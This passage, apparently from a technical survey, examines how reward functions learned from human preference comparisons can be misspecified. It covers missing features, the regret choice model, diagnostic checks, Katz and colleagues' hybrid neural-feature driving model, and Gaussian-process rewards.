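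A linear reward with non-negative weights can't make every Pareto-optimal option the best one. Suppose a car has three options, with speed and clearance scores of (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.45, 0.45) for C. C is a compromise that many people might like. With a weight of 1 on each feature, A and B get a reward of 1 and C gets 0.9. Moving weight from one feature to the other leaves C at 0.9 and raises either A or B, so no non-negative weights can make C the best option.

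A designer who knows what the person wants can define each feature so that its value is highest for that behavior. Otherwise, the shape of the reward function has to be learned from data. Researchers have tried this by fitting a nonlinear function of hand-chosen features for a robot that plays mini-golf.

### A missing feature

Omitting a feature can do worse than lower accuracy, because it can reverse the sign of another feature's weight. Suppose a person's true reward is progress minus 2 × closeness to other cars, and the designer included only progress. In the training queries, the car that makes more progress also drives closer to the others, and the difference in closeness is always 0.8 times the difference in progress. The true difference in reward is then

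Δprogress − 2 × 0.8 × Δprogress = −0.6 × Δprogress.

With enough answers, the fitted weight on progress is −0.6. The person likes progress, but the learned reward penalises it.

| Query | Difference in progress | Difference in closeness | True difference in reward | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training query | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Another training query | 2 | 1.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
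| Empty road | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Overtaking with more room | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.6 |

The training data can't reveal the error, because the model gives every answer the same probability as the true reward would. It would do equally well on held-out queries of the same kind. On an empty road, however, it predicts every comparison wrongly, and a planner using the learned reward would keep the car as still as possible.

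Real correlations are rarely this exact. Suppose the difference in progress is always 1, and the difference in closeness is 0.3 in half the queries and 1.3 in the other half. The average difference in closeness is still 0.8, but the true reward differences are now 0.4 and −1.6, and the fitted weight is about −0.48. The sign is still wrong, and the weight is closer to zero because the variation in closeness makes the person's choices look careless when progress is the only feature.

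### Features too coarse to tell people apart

Participants in the driving study by Sadigh and colleagues reached similar weights, which led to almost indistinguishable driving. Katz and colleagues later found the same with the four hand-coded features. They asked 15 licensed drivers 100 queries each, then picked each driver's highest-reward trajectory from 10,000 candidates. The trajectories were nearly identical for all but one driver, who had chosen many backward trajectories and whose best trajectory began by reversing.

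The drivers may have wanted the same thing, but the features would also have hidden some differences. Suppose one driver always wants to merge half a unit ahead of another car, and a second always wants to merge half a unit behind it. The collision feature is −0.47 in both positions. If the two trajectories also tie on lane, speed and heading, ψ is zero and the drivers' answers leave the posterior unchanged. Only the other queries affect the weights, so if both drivers answer those the same way, for example by preferring to avoid collisions and stay on the road, they get the same weights.

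The features may also conflict too little for the weights to matter much. A car that drives straight along a lane centre at speed 1 gets the best possible score on lane, speed and heading. If it can also stay clear of the other car, almost any positive weights lead to the same trajectory. Similar trajectories are therefore weak evidence that two people have similar preferences, since their weights could be very different.

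### Totals that hide order and worst moments

The linear model uses only feature totals, so reordering a trajectory's feature values doesn't change its reward. For example, a ride that begins gently and ends roughly gets the same reward as one with the same feature values in reverse order.

Summing a feature over time steps can also hide a single bad moment. Suppose car A has a closeness of 0.1 in each of ten time steps, for a total of 1.0, while car B has a closeness of 0.01 in nine steps and 0.9 in the tenth, for a total of 0.99. A reward that penalises total closeness scores B slightly higher, even though B nearly hit something. Squaring the closeness at each step changes the totals to 0.10 for A and 0.81 for B, so a steeper formula can better match the preferences of someone who dislikes near misses. The closest-approach feature in the extended driving task measures near misses directly.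 Sums also ignore the order of events, so capturing order requires a feature that depends on time or is defined on the whole trajectory.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm so that the cup it was moving stayed close to the table. The robot's feature was the sum of the distances to the table at each step, so the best trajectory would drop straight to the table and then travel just above it. Most participants instead lowered the cup gradually, which looks smoother and more natural. Judged by the feature, a typical demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt at the task. The 12 demonstrations together still pointed to the right feature, so more data did help here.

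### Why more answers do not help

Bayesian updating compares candidate weights only with one another, so the posterior concentrates on the ones that fit best, even when none of them is right.

This can happen quickly in the speed example. One answer preferring 0.6 to 0.2 and one preferring 0.6 to 1.0 have a joint probability of 0.25 if w = 0 and 0.240 if w = 1, so each such pair raises the odds of w = 0 over w = 1 by about 4%. After 200 answers (100 pairs), the odds have grown by a factor of 53, and after 800 answers by a factor of about eight million. The algorithm ends up assigning almost all the probability to weights near zero, which would mean that speed hardly matters to the person, even though they chose 0.6 every time.

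The mix of queries also determines which wrong weight the algorithm learns. If three quarters of the queries compare 0.6 with 0.2, the fitted weight is about 2.7, and a planner will drive at full speed. If three quarters compare 0.6 with 1.0, the weight is about −2.7, and the planner will drive as slowly as it can. The person's preferences are the same in both cases, so a weight that changes a lot with the mix of queries is a warning sign.

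Active querying doesn't fix a missing feature and can make it harder to notice. If two trajectories have equal feature totals but differ in something the designer forgot, comparing them would expose the missing feature. But that query has an information gain of zero, so the information-gain rule won't favor it. Katz and colleagues avoided this rule because its queries could be unrealistic. In one query, the robot car crashed repeatedly into the other car in one trajectory, and left the road and drove backwards in the other. They instead used Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer's rule, which shows the best trajectories for two conflicting sets of weights. These look more like driving, but the hand-coded features still determine which differences the person sees.

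### Estimating whether any weights explain the person

Bobu and colleagues learn the choice consistency β alongside the weights, using demonstrations and physical corrections rather than comparisons. They model a demonstration as a choice among all possible trajectories, instead of two, with each trajectory's probability proportional to exp(β × reward). They fix the length of the weight vector at 1 so that β has a definite scale. The algorithm keeps a joint probability distribution over the weights and β. If some weights explain the demonstration well, the distribution favors high values of β for those weights. If none do, it shifts toward low values of β for all of them, and the algorithm learns little about the weights.

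The three options from earlier show why this works. If someone demonstrates the compromise, C, every set of non-negative weights gives it a reward below the average of the three options. The best fit is therefore β = 0, which means that the person chose at random and C had a probability of one third. With β = 5 and all the weight on speed, the probability would be only 0.06.

A single comparison can't show that the features are misspecified, so detecting this requires looking at many answers together. If the person chooses C over A, a high weight on clearance explains the choice, and if they choose C over B, a high weight on speed does. Only the two choices together rule out all non-negative weights.

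In their demonstration study, Bobu and colleagues asked the same 12 people to move a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β to the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance no feature measured, β was low for every set of weights.

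With a different starting position, the method failed for some participants. They again tried to protect their bodies, but some of their paths also stayed well away from the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. This is the missing-feature problem from the progress example, with distance to the laptop acting as a proxy for distance to the body. Other participants took paths that ignored the laptop, and β was low for those. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence because the varied paths broke the correlation between the two distances, but the robot still slightly favored the laptop explanation.

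For corrections, a person pushes the robot while it moves, and the robot has to respond almost immediately. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, introduced a faster estimate for this case. The robot works out how the push changes its features, then finds the smallest push that would have had the same effect. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

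where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest one and k is the number of dimensions of the push. If someone pushes straight down and the cup moves closer to the table, the two are similar and β̂ is high. If they push mostly sideways and the cup happens to move down a little, a much smaller push would have done the same, so they probably wanted something else. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the correction, and it changes its weights less when that probability is low.

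Bobu and colleagues first calibrated this estimate on recorded pushes from 12 people. They then ran a user study with 12 participants and four tasks, in which a robot carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had the feature that the participant was trying to correct in two tasks and lacked it in the other two. Each participant used both the new method and a standard one that learned fully from every push. The new method produced trajectories whose features were significantly closer to the intended ones when the feature was missing, and the two methods did not differ significantly when it was present.

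Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly between methods. This is expected because the new method reduces the damage from a missing feature but does not supply the feature. The sample was small, 10 of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told everyone which behaviour to aim for. The 2020 paper reports the same corrections study, so it doesn't count as a replication.

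Low confidence can result from a missing feature or from a wrong model of how people choose, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two. They also warn that a more flexible reward model makes it easier to find weights that explain any single input, so detection requires more data, and more varied data.

### When the choice model is wrong

Even with the right reward, predictions of people's preferences will be poor if people don't compare trajectories by adding up reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) gives the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads towards the wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people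 would probably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far a clip departs from the best possible behaviour. They call this departure *regret*. If V(s) is the highest total reward that an agent could still obtain from state s, then in a deterministic task

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end)).

A clip of perfect behaviour has a regret of zero, and any mistake makes the regret positive. The probability of choosing clip 1 is the logistic function of clip 2's regret minus clip 1's. Suppose each step costs 1 point until an agent reaches its goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But the first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that people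 will choose the first 98% of the time.

To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. After removing participants who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Both models used the true reward function, with only its scale fitted to the choices. On held-out choices, the average logistic loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. A loss of 0.57 means that the probabilities the model gave to people's actual choices had a geometric mean of about 0.57, so even the better model left much unexplained.

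The reward function was correct, so missing features can't explain why the summed-reward model fit worse. Knox and colleagues also used each choice model to learn a reward from the same answers. With small sets of answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With larger sets, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually still had a small advantage.

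Regret also has drawbacks. Computing V requires solving a planning problem for each candidate reward, so Knox and colleagues had to approximate it when learning. The model also assumes that people can recognise good behaviour. The participants had just learned the rules and the exact rewards, so the results don't show whether regret describes people's choices as well in tasks where nobody has told them the reward.

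In the driving simulation, both trajectories in a query start from the same state, so V(start) cancels. The regret model then predicts choices from w·ψ plus the difference in V(end). If an algorithm assumes summed reward, the choices of a person who considers what will happen after the clip therefore look as if the designer left out a feature.

### A diagnostic procedure

A sensible check starts by measuring how consistently the person answers, because no reward model can reliably predict answers that the person would not repeat. This means asking some queries twice, far enough apart that the person is unlikely to remember them, and swapping the order of the trajectories. Suppose the person chooses the same trajectory both times in 82% of the repeated queries. They may choose their usual favourite 90% of the time on every query, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the best possible accuracy is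 then 90%. Or they may be certain about 64% of the queries and answer the rest at random, which lowers the best possible accuracy to 82%. In general, if the agreement rate is a and the repeated answers are independent, the best possible accuracy lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. With 50 repeated queries, the agreement rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

The next step is to compare this range with the model's *predictive accuracy*, the share of the person's held-out choices that it predicts correctly. If the model gets 68% right when the person's consistency would allow at least 82%, noise can't account for the whole gap. The repeated and held-out queries should be of the same kind, because some queries are much harder than others, such as those that volume removal tends to choose. Katz and colleagues gave every participant the same separate set of 75 queries, which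 also makes people easier to compare. Each person needs their own check, because pooling people who disagree would make a good feature list look poor.

Plotting accuracy against the number of training answers helps distinguish a shortage of data from misspecification. If accuracy is still rising, more answers may be enough. If it levels off well below the range the person's consistency allows, the features or the choice model is more likely to be misspecified.

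Another check is to look for answers that no weights can satisfy together. Each answer has a feature difference, which is the chosen trajectory's features minus the rejected one's. A set of answers is contradictory if these differences can be multiplied by non-negative numbers, not all zero, so that they add up to zero. In the speed example, the differences are 0.4 and −0.4, which already add up to zero. Asking those queries again shows whether the person made a mistake. If the answers stay the same, the model needs changing. But if someone repeatedly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no fixed reward function can fit, so better trajectory features won't help.

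Patterns in the remaining errors suggest what to test next. To find them, one can subtract the predicted probability of τ_A from the actual answer (1 or 0) for each held-out query and plot the result against quantities both on and off the feature list.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Follow-up query |
|---|---|---|
| The person often changes their answer to a repeated query | Noise, or trajectories that are too similar | The same kind of choice with a larger difference |
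| The model underrates middle values of a feature | Wrong formula | A middle value against each extreme, with the other features equal |
| Errors rise with a quantity that is not on the list | Missing feature | Equal feature totals, but different values of that quantity |
| Accuracy falls in new settings | Missing feature that was correlated with a listed one | Pairs that break the correlation |
| The model overrates trajectories with one brief near miss | A total that hides the worst moment | Equal totals, with the danger either spread out or concentrated |
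| Errors depend on what is about to happen when a clip ends | Wrong choice model | The same clips, continued until the outcome is clear |

Pairs with equal feature totals are especially useful because the linear model treats each one as a coin toss. If someone chooses the smoother ride in ten out of ten such pairs, the probability of a result that one-sided is only about 0.2% under the model. The ten pairs should be new, because anyone who checks twenty possible features against the same 75 answers will probably find one that seems to matter by chance.

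The designer can distinguish a missing feature from a wrong choice model by continuing both clips until they reach equally good situations, so that V(end) is equal. If the clips also start in the same state and the task is deterministic, the summed-reward and regret models make identical predictions. Errors that disappear after this change probably came from the choice model, while any that remain probably come from the features or some other way people depart from both models.

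A model can be accurate on ordinary held-out queries and still be missing a feature, as the progress example shows. To detect this, the designer has to find queries in which quantities that usually go together vary separately, such as fast driving on an empty road. Learned features need the same checks, because they can pick up accidental patterns in the data or reflect poor human supervision.

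## Learning an extra feature from the same comparisons

When a hand-coded model's errors follow a pattern, a designer can add another feature and refit the weights, but first has to guess the right formula for it. Katz and colleagues instead trained a neural network to learn the extra feature from the answers each driver had already given.

### How the network learns

Their mixed feature model uses the network's output, φ_nn, alongside the four hand-coded driving features and gives it its own weight, w_nn. At each time step, the network's four inputs (the robot car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car) feed 100 hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. A single output unit combines the hidden units' values and applies tanh, an S-shaped function that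 ranges from −1 to 1, which keeps the learned feature on a similar scale to the hand-coded ones.

The network scores one state at a time and the model still adds up the scores, so the learned feature can't represent the order of events either. The network also receives no information that the hand-coded formulas lack, so it can't supply a missing quantity, such as jerkiness or the human-driven car's speed. But it can correct the shape of a formula, for example by giving a driver a preferred speed other than 1. It can also combine quantities, so that speed counts against the robot car only when the other car is near.

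In the hypothetical query from the first section, the robot car hangs back in trajectory A, and in trajectory B it drives at full speed alongside the other car, one lane over. With a weight of 1 on every hand-coded feature, A's average reward is higher by 0.73, so the hand-coded model gives B a probability of 0.33. Suppose the driver picks B. Training then raises the network's output in states like those in B and lowers it in states like those in A. If the learned feature averaged 0.6 over B and −0.3 over A, with a weight of 1, B would lead by 0.17 and its probability would rise to 0.54. As in ordinary logistic regression, choices to which the model already gives a high probability have little effect on training.

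Training minimises the same logistic regression loss as before, averaged over the N queries:

L = −(1/N) Σₙ [yₙ ln Pₙ + (1 − yₙ) ln(1 − Pₙ)].

As before, yₙ is 1 if the driver chose τ_A and 0 otherwise, but Pₙ, the model's probability of τ_A, now depends on the network as well as the weights. The published formula lacks the minus sign at the front and has a minus where the plus should be. Minimising it would push the probability of τ_A towards zero in every query, whatever the driver chose. The model would then always predict τ_B, which doesn't fit the accuracies in the paper, so the signs are presumably a misprint.

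The weights on the hand-coded features start at the estimates from the active queries, and w_nn and the network start at random values. In every epoch (one pass through the training answers), NADAM, a version of gradient descent, adjusts the network. The old weights may no longer suit the network as its output changes, so Katz and colleagues also update the weights, but only every 20 epochs. They found that these infrequent updates worked better, since the active queries had already provided good starting weights.

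When the loss includes a neural network, it can have many local minima, and different random starts can lead to different features. Katz and colleagues therefore trained 40 networks for each driver and kept the five that best predicted a separate set of validation answers.

### Showing drivers realistic trajectories

The queries came from a rule that Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) had used in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* to model how air taxis would land. They wanted an expert to compare plausible landings, but methods that choose queries only for their informativeness may not produce landings at all.

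To choose the two conflicting sets of weights whose best trajectories a query will show, the algorithm draws a sample from the current posterior and finds the pair wᵢ and wⱼ that maximises

p(wᵢ) p(wⱼ) + μ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖.

The first term favours sets of weights that fit the answers so far, the second favours sets that differ from each other, and μ sets the balance between them. In the driving study, the algorithm then searches for the highest-reward trajectory under each set of weights, starting from ten random points because the search can stop at a local optimum.

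In the landing study, which had three unknown weights and a simulated expert, the rule did badly at low values of μ, probably because the two sets of weights were too similar to produce a useful question. Performance improved as μ rose and levelled off once μ reached about 500. At that setting, the estimated weights converged after about 40 queries, which would take a real expert roughly 15 minutes. Random errors in 10% of the answers did little harm. The estimate still came close to the true weights when 20% of the answers were wrong, but not at 30%.

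The driving study instead uses unnormalised posterior values for p(w), which may upset the balance between the two terms. These values are proportional to the product of the probabilities of all the answers so far. After 50 answers with a typical probability of 0.8, that product is about 0.00001. With μ at 500, the distance term would be far larger than the first term, and the rule would pick the two most different sets of weights in the sample. Both would usually still be plausible, because the sampler seldom draws unlikely weights.

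The rule also compares weights rather than trajectories. Two very different sets of weights can share the same best trajectory, and a query built from them would give the algorithm almost no information. A trajectory can also be optimal for some reward without being sensible. For example, if the weight on speed is close to zero, a car that reverses down its lane while facing forwards loses almost no reward, as long as it stays clear of the other car.

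Katz and colleagues trained the networks only after the drivers had finished answering, so no query targeted the networks' uncertainty. Biyik and colleagues had argued in 2020 that neural networks add so many parameters that active querying becomes impractical or loses its advantage. Katz and colleagues avoided this problem by querying only about the four hand-coded weights, but the networks then had to learn from questions designed for a different purpose.

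### How much predictions improved

Katz and colleagues trained each driver's networks on the first 70 of that driver's 100 active queries and used the other 30 for validation. They then tested the models on the 75 queries that were the same for every driver. The mixed model predicted more test answers than the hand-coded model for 14 of the 15 drivers, with gains of 2% to 21%. The exception was user 3, whose hand-coded model was the most accurate in the study. Katz and colleagues also tried more than one learned feature, but the extra features were redundant and gave no significant improvement.

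The networks improved predictions on 75 new queries for almost every driver, so they must have done more than memorise the training answers. They could easily have memorised them, since each network's parameters add up to 601 and there were only 70 training answers.

The largest gain is convincing on its own, but the smallest could be chance, judging by some simple calculations that are not in the paper. For one driver at 80% accuracy, a 75-query test has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If the published gains are percentage points, the smallest is one or two answers and the largest is about 16. Suppose the two models disagree on 20 of the 75 queries. A gain of 16 answers means that the mixed model is right on 18 of the 20, and a result that good would happen by luck about once in 5,000 times. A gain of two answers means that it is right on 11, which would happen by luck 41%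 of the time.

The pattern across drivers is stronger evidence. If each driver were equally likely to gain or lose, the probability that at least 14 of 15 would gain would be 16/32,768, or about 0.0005. This calculation treats the drivers as independent, although they all answered the same test queries. The result is evidence that other drivers would also gain on these 75 queries, but it does not show whether the gains would hold on a different kind of query.

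The error bars in the paper show how much accuracy varied among the five selected networks, all trained and tested on the same driver's answers, so they don't measure either kind of uncertainty. The selection was also noisy, because there were only 30 validation answers. Each answer changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, and the standard error at 80% accuracy is about 7 points, so some of the five were probably selected by luck. That luck inflates the validation scores but not the test scores.

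Gains tended to be smaller for drivers whose hand-coded models were already accurate. Katz and colleagues reasonably infer that the hand-coded features suited those drivers, leaving the network little to learn. But part of this pattern could be a statistical artefact. The gain is the mixed model's accuracy minus the hand-coded model's, so a driver whose hand-coded model happened to do badly on these 75 queries would tend to show a larger gain even if the network helped everyone equally.

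### Other explanations for the gain

The mixed model adds a feature to the baseline, and gradient descent also adjusts the weights on the four hand-coded features. The baseline appears to use the weights from the active queries without further fitting, so they could be worse than the best-fitting weights for those same four features.

This could happen if the length of w is limited, as in the landing study, where the weights had to add up to 1. Such a limit can make a consistent driver look careless, so the posterior stays wide and its average lies closer to equal weights than the answers justify. Refitting the weights could correct this without the network. With only four weights and 100 answers, refitting probably can't explain a gain of 21 points, but it could explain a gain of 2. Researchers could check this by refitting the four weights on the same 70 answers without the network and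 using the result as the baseline.

*FeatureLearningPrefs*, the code Katz, Maleki and colleagues released with the paper, takes the starting weights from the end of the 100-query run. This suggests that the 30 validation answers had already influenced the models they later helped to select. The test answers were separate, so this would not bias the main result. If the baseline used the same weights, it drew on 100 answers while the network was trained on 70, which would make the comparison slightly harder for the mixed model.

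The gain also depends on how good the hand-coded features were. If the sign error in the published lane formula was also in the code, the baseline had no working lane feature, and part of the gain came from making up for that mistake. Even with the correct formula, a designer might have achieved some of the gain by fitting the preferred speed to the answers, or by adding one feature that combines speed and distance. The results show that the four features were not enough for most drivers, but Katz and colleagues did not compare the network with a better hand-coded list.

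The test queries are another limitation. Katz and colleagues built them by drawing random pairs of hand-coded weights and finding a locally optimal trajectory for each. These queries are a reasonable test of the hand-coded model. If a driver's choices followed some fixed weighting of the four features, that model should predict them well, apart from noise and errors in estimating the weights. Consistent gains on these queries are therefore evidence that the hand-coded reward was misspecified.

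They are much weaker evidence that the mixed reward is safe to optimise. Every trajectory in the test was at least locally optimal for some hand-coded reward. A planner that uses the mixed reward looks for trajectories on which the network's output is also high, and these may include states that never appeared in a query. The network's output for those states was never checked against the driver's answers.

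### What the networks rewarded

To interpret the networks, Katz and colleagues plotted their output while changing one or two inputs and holding the rest fixed. For user 1, they first varied the heading of a car travelling at 80% of full speed in the centre lane, half a unit from the other car. The learned feature peaked sharply at 90°, straight down the road, and fell quickly to its minimum on either side. The hand-coded heading feature falls more gradually and treats facing backwards as worse than facing sideways. The learned feature therefore penalised small deviations much more heavily than the hand-coded one, but barely distinguished between large ones.

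Katz and colleagues then held the speed and heading fixed and mapped the feature's value across the road. The value was lower near the other car and outside the lanes, and highest just to the left of the other car. They interpret this as a preference for maintaining speed and keeping up with traffic.

Other interpretations also fit. The network receives the robot car's position across the road but not the human-driven car's. In every query, the human-driven car moves from the right lane to the middle one, leaving the left lane free. A driver who likes to pass on the left and a driver who prefers the left lane when another car is near could therefore give the same answers. Separating these preferences would require queries that put the human-driven car in the left lane. This accidental pattern is an example of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies what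 the person cares about.

Because the network's inputs don't distinguish ahead from behind, the map for user 1 was also symmetrical from front to back. Katz and colleagues trained a new network with a fifth input,

(y_r − y_h) / (v_r − v_h),

which is positive when the gap along the road is widening and negative when it is closing. If both cars drive straight at constant speeds, its size is the time since they were level, or the time until they will be. This broke the symmetry. User 1's feature still favoured the area to the left of the other car, but now gave higher values in front of it than behind it. Adding the input did not have the same effect for every driver.

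The fifth input is an awkward choice. When the two cars have the same speed, the formula divides by zero. At a gap of half a unit, a speed difference of 0.01 gives 50 and a difference of −0.01 gives −50, although the two situations are almost identical. The ratio alone also doesn't distinguish front from back, since a car that is ahead and pulling away can have the same value as one that is behind and falling back. The network can often distinguish these cases using the robot car's speed, because the other car drives the same way every time. The difference y_r − y_h would have provided the missing information without these problems.

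The other drivers' networks mostly favoured driving straight ahead and penalised reversing, to different degrees. At least one favoured turning right, but according to Katz and colleagues, the hand-coded heading feature had enough weight to cancel that tendency.

### Different trajectories for different drivers

With only the hand-coded features, almost all the drivers had the same best trajectory. When Katz and colleagues used the mixed features instead, the best trajectories varied between drivers. All except user 3's stayed on the road and avoided collisions.

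Katz and colleagues conclude that the learned feature personalises driving better, though they describe this evidence as qualitative. Varied trajectories don't have to reflect varied preferences, because networks with different random starts can lead to different trajectories even when trained on the same answers. Katz and colleagues had five selected networks per driver, so they could have checked whether one driver's five trajectories resembled each other more than they resembled other drivers'. A more direct test would ask each driver to choose between their own trajectory and someone else's.

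Hand-coded features also don't always produce similar driving across users. Biyik and colleagues' 2024 study of batch querying found that users' preferences in the same driving environment fell into two groups, and the resulting behaviour differed somewhat between them. The near-identical trajectories in the study by Katz and colleagues may therefore be partly due to the particular drivers, queries and feature formulas.

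User 3's result shows the risk of adding a feature when the simpler model already works. The network did not improve the predictions, and it replaced a trajectory much like the other drivers' with an unsafe one. A designer using this method would do well to keep the hand-coded model as a fallback and use the network only when it clearly improves held-out predictions.

### What the hand-coded weights still mean

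Katz and colleagues kept the hand-coded features partly so that people could interpret the reward. But once a network also takes heading as an input, the heading weight no longer shows heading's full effect on the reward.

For any list of numbers c, the mixed reward can be rewritten as

w_hc·φ_hc + w_nn φ_nn = (w_hc − c)·φ_hc + (w_nn φ_nn + c·φ_hc).

The second bracket is a function of the state, like the original learned feature. If the network can produce it, the two versions predict every choice equally well but have different hand-coded weights. For example, if a driver's reward includes 0.5 sin(θ_r) for heading, the hand-coded weight could be 0.5 with the network adding nothing, 0.1 with the network adding 0.4 sin(θ_r), or 0.9 with the network subtracting 0.4 sin(θ_r). Someone reading only the weight could therefore misjudge how much heading matters to the driver.

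In the driving model, the network can closely reproduce the lane, speed and heading features, because each depends on a single network input. It can only approximate the collision feature, because it doesn't receive the gaps across and along the road separately. Requiring the hand-coded weights to be nonnegative doesn't solve the problem, since the network's output can still fall as a hand-coded feature rises, cancelling that feature's effect, as happened with the network that favoured turning right. The final weights depend partly on the driver's answers, their starting values and how often training updates them.

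Researchers who study how people choose between products or ways of travelling have measured how large the resulting errors can be. In *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018) simulated choices between two options. Three variables affected the choices linearly, and two more mattered only through their product. They fitted several models to 1,000 choices, tested them on 200 more, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The table gives the average errors for two of the linear weights and their ratio.

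| Model | Test accuracy | Error in first weight | Error in second weight | Error in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula, fitted weights | 77% | 6% | 14% | 11% |
| Linear in all five variables | 66% | 27% | 27% | 16% |
| Linear part and network, same inputs | 75% | 60% | 74% | 460% |
| Linear part and network, separate inputs | 76% | 7% | 15% | 11% |

Sharing the inputs barely affected the predictions but made the weights useless. The simple linear model predicted far worse, yet its estimate of the ratio between the two weights was nearly as accurate as the true formula's. Testing predictive accuracy therefore does not reveal when the weights learned alongside a network have become meaningless.

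Sifringer and colleagues solve this by never giving the same variable to both parts. This works less well if the two sets of variables are strongly correlated, because the network can then use its own inputs as substitutes for the others. *Combining Discrete Choice Models and Neural Networks through Embeddings* (2021) restates the rule for a later model of the same type. In the driving study, the hand-coded features already use the position, heading, speed and distance, so separate inputs would leave the network with quantities such as jerkiness or the other car's speed. The network could then look for missing features but could no longer correct the shape of the speed feature or combine speed with distance.

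A designer can also let the two parts share inputs and separate their effects after training. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) describes a method that finds the part of the network's output that is a weighted sum of the hand-coded features and moves it into the weights on those features. The network keeps only the remainder, and the total prediction doesn't change.

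The same method applies to differences between trajectories. Suppose heading is the only hand-coded feature and its weight after training is 0.2. The "network" column below is w_nn times the difference in the learned feature.

| Query | Difference in heading feature | Network | Total difference in reward | Network after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
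| 3 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

A least-squares fit of the network column to a multiple of the heading column gives a coefficient of 0.4. Adding this to the hand-coded weight raises it from 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves the small remainders in the last column. The totals don't change, so query 2 still has 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The original weight of 0.2 was only a third of the linear effect of heading.

In simulations where the true weights ranged from −2.5 to 2.5, Rügamer found that the typical error in the uncorrected weights was usually above 1.5, as large as the average weight. The correction recovered the true weights well. In reward learning, however, the least-squares fit depends on which queries go into it, so a different set of trajectories would give somewhat different weights. The corrected weight summarises the network's linear effect over those queries, but the remainder can still matter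 for particular trajectories.

Earlier methods imposed the separation during training. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) proves that this makes the linear part unique. The *deepregression* software (2021) uses the method to recover a slope of 2 from 1,000 noisy points, even though a network also receives the same input. But Rügamer found that imposing the constraint during training slows learning and can hurt predictions. On one of six benchmark datasets, the mean squared error was 113 with the constraint and 14 when he applied the correction afterwards. The problem still arises in other fields. *findr* (2026), which combines a linear model and a network for credit-risk decisions, also removes the linear part from the network's features.

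Katz and colleagues used neither remedy, so the weights on their hand-coded features should be interpreted with care, even where predictions improved. Plotting the whole reward against speed or heading is safer than interpreting the hand-coded or learned part alone, because the whole reward includes any duplication or cancellation between them.

### Follow-up work to 2026

Katz and colleagues proposed updating the learned feature between queries, so later queries could test what the network had learned. They also suggested pooling the answers to learn a feature that improves predictions for all users.

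*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) later described robots that learn rewards without predefined features, from several kinds of human input. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) uses people's exploratory actions to learn the features. This separates learning what a feature measures from learning how much it matters. Katz and colleagues used the same 70 answers for both.

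Other recent work focuses on choosing better questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot divides the features into groups and directs queries towards those whose weights the comparisons are meant to determine. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), participants answered six queries per task for a robot working at a table or travelling across different surfaces. The instructions they received defined a true reward that was linear in a fixed list of features, so the researchers could measure how accurately each method recovered the weights. Because the list was complete, an extra learned feature would have added nothing, so a study of this kind can't test the main claim of Katz and colleagues.

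## Nonlinear rewards over hand-chosen features

A designer may know that speed and distance matter to a person without knowing which speed the person likes, or how close is too close at that speed. In that case the list of features is right and the weighted sum is the problem. Instead of training a network alongside the sum, the designer can keep the features and replace the sum with a flexible function f:

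R(τ) = f(Φ(τ)).

With a nonlinear reward, the features can be plain measurements. For the driving simulation, Biyik and colleagues' 2020 method uses the distance to the other car, the speed, the heading angle and the distance to the nearest lane centre. These features have no exponentials or preferred speeds built in, so the method has to learn the shape of the reward function from the person's answers.

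### A probability distribution over functions

Biyik and colleagues model f with a *Gaussian process*. This is a probability distribution over whole functions, whereas the linear method keeps one over weights, so it has no list of parameters to fit. For any finite set of trajectories, it treats their rewards as jointly normal, and a formula called the *kernel* gives the covariance between any two of them. The usual kernel is exp(−θ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖²), which is near 1 for trajectories with similar features and near 0 for very different ones. An answer about one trajectory therefore shifts the reward estimates for similar trajectories and barely changes those for very different ones.

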